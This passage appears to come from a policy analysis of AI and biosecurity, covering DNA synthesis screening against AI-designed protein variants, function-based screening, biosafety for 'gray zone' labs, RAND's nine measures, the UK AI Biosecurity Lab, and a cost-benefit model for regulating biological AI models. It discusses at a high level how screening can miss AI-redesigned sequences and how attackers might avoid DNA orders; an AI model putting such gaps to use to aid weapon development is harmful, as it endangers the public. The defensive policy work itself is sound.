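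After the developers updated the software, the team repeated the test. This time the software caught 97% of the sequences judged most dangerous, Donlon reports for the engineering site GlobalSpec. The 3% it missed may overstate the danger, because the variants existed only on a computer and nobody knows how many would have worked as proteins. But the team designed both the test and the repair, so the software might do worse against designs from a newer model.

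A detection rate of 97% could still be a strong deterrent. If misses were random, someone who kept placing orders would set off about 32 alarms, on average, before an order got through (0.97 ÷ 0.03). Misses are unlikely to be entirely random, though, so the true number could be much lower. The alarms matter only if sellers report them and someone connects the reports, so the new policy's reporting duty may be as valuable as better software.

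The update also helps only with new versions of proteins that experts already consider dangerous. One expert told the Science Media Centre that predicting entirely new proteins of concern is a significant future challenge.

One response is to screen by function, using software that predicts what a sequence does rather than measuring what it resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) argues for this approach. Current software mostly defines a sequence of concern by the organism it came from, so it can flag a harmless gene from a dangerous virus and pass a harmful sequence that resembles nothing on its list. Reliable predictions of function would reduce both errors and spare legitimate customers some delays.

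*Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* suggests that such software would need powerful biological AI models. A rule that made all biological AI models harder to build could therefore weaken the screening that protects against the dangerous ones. Screening by function would strengthen the case for leaving most biological AI models alone. But access to the screening model would probably need to be managed, because a model that can tell which unfamiliar proteins are harmful would also interest an attacker.

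### Dangers that involve no DNA order

Some routes to a biological weapon don't involve buying DNA. Dangerous pathogens exist in nature and in laboratory collections, and Gronvall notes that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without having it made from scratch. An LLM that helped with such work would be just as useful to an attacker even if every DNA seller screened orders perfectly.

Border checks might catch some of this material, but Atanda (2026) finds in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* that American border agents lack standard procedures for identifying the suspect biological material they seize.

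State programmes are the hardest for DNA screening to stop, because a government can make its own DNA or instruct its suppliers not to ask questions. Screening abroad might slow such a programme slightly, but a state with capable laboratories would hardly depend on foreign suppliers.

### Safer laboratories

Synthesis screening also does little to prevent accidents by honest customers. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (2026) argues that policymakers have focused too much on deliberate misuse. AI lets more people attempt more ambitious experiments, so total accidents could rise even if each experiment became safer. If the number of risky experiments doubled and the accident rate fell by a quarter, accidents would still rise by 50%.

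GovAI worries especially about "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, who mean no harm but work at the edge of normal safety rules or outside them. It recommends four first steps:

- require proof of good biosafety before giving someone access to the riskiest AI models and other controlled tools;
- keep a central register of accidents and near misses that involve AI;
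- have insurers, funders and investors take biosafety standards into account;
- set containment standards for automated laboratories, including conditions under which an experiment must stop for review.

Only the first depends on deciding which AI models are risky. The others would apply to laboratories whatever software they used. They could also expose deliberate misuse, because someone who ignores the required procedures is easier to notice when everyone else follows them. Hobbyists may be the hardest to reach, since many have no grant, investor or insurer. GovAI presents biosafety as a foundation for other defences and does not expect it to replace measures against catastrophic attacks.

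### RAND's nine measures

In August 2026, RAND published a report on preventing AI-assisted attacks at least ten times as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) explains that the researchers considered six kinds of attacker, from a poorly equipped individual to a state nearly as advanced as the United States. Cutting off information and materials may stop the individual but would mostly fail against the state, which is easier to deter because it has more to lose. Some ideological groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

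RAND therefore proposed nine measures with four aims, which Axios describes. The table lists an approach under each aim, with an assessment of whether it depends on AI rules.

| Aim | Approach | Does it need rules for AI models or data? |
|---|---|---|
| Manage information | Protect the biological AI models and datasets that are easiest to misuse | Yes |
| Disrupt access to materials | Make it harder to get what a weapon requires | No |
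| Detect misuse | Combine warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies | Partly, because AI companies would have to look for misuse and share what they find |
| Deter attackers | Prepare public health systems so well that an attack promises less | No |

The report therefore gives limited support for using physical controls instead of AI rules. It recommends both, since a person who gets past one measure may run into another. Combining warnings from DNA sellers and AI companies seems especially useful. A seller that refuses an odd order and an AI company that bans an odd user may each see no reason to investigate further until someone notices that both dealt with the same person.

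Several of these measures would be weaker if the United States acted alone. All would take time, and the hardest would take more than four years to build, so governments cannot count on them when deciding what to do about models released next year.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

A government can also use AI to limit the damage from an outbreak. In October 2026 the UK announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments. This work would help against a natural outbreak, an accident or an attack, so it would be worth funding even if AI never contributed to a biological weapon.

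The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts total support at up to £300 million, but only £100 million is government funding. The rest comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as computing, usage credits and special access to their models. The lab's scientists may find this more useful than cash if they would have bought the same services anyway. But this support also makes the lab dependent on two companies that the government may need to regulate, which is a good reason to keep the lab separate from UK AISI.

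The lab has not yet produced results, and faster vaccines would not help the first people infected. Gronvall still wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, because screening is only one defence among many. Preparedness is the only defence that works after the others have failed.

### Which AI models would still need rules?

Good screening of DNA orders would weaken the case for broad AI rules by reducing H, the harm that a rule prevents by covering one dangerous model. In the worked example on scope, covering the 270 smaller biological AI models was worthwhile only if H was more than 67.5 times c, the burden of covering one model.

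The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030 and 90% of suppliers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It also wants to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are weak. As a rough estimate, if 80% of suppliers screened, 90% of those succeeded, and an attacker made one attempt with a randomly chosen supplier, that attempt would fail 72% of the time.

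If H was 100c without screening, screening would lower it to 28c. Covering the smaller biological AI models would then no longer be worthwhile, but covering frontier models and large biological AI models still would be, because that requires an H of only 5c. If half of all attackers needed no DNA order, screening would lower H only to 64c, which is barely low enough to leave the smaller models out.

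This average combines models whose designs screening would probably catch with models whose designs it might miss. If an attacker used a model to redesign a well-known toxin, updated software would probably recognise the order, so regulating that model would add little. If a model could design a harmful protein unlike any known one, screening might miss the order and H would stay near 100c. Reviewing such a model would be worthwhile if it had more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. Screening therefore supports exempting most small biological AI models, but not those that can design working sequences with no recognisable relation to a known hazard.

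DNA screening is even less of a reason to exempt frontier LLMs from AI rules, because much of the help they could give an attacker would never show up in a DNA order. The Belfer Center therefore recommends universal screening alongside rules for AI models.

All of this assumes screening that does not yet exist. The American policy is not fully in force and still does not cover private buyers. Legislators who want to rely on screening could make the exemption for small models depend on how well screening works. NTI wants NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences. If the detection rate in those tests fell below a preset level, officials could start reviewing the models whose designs the software missed.
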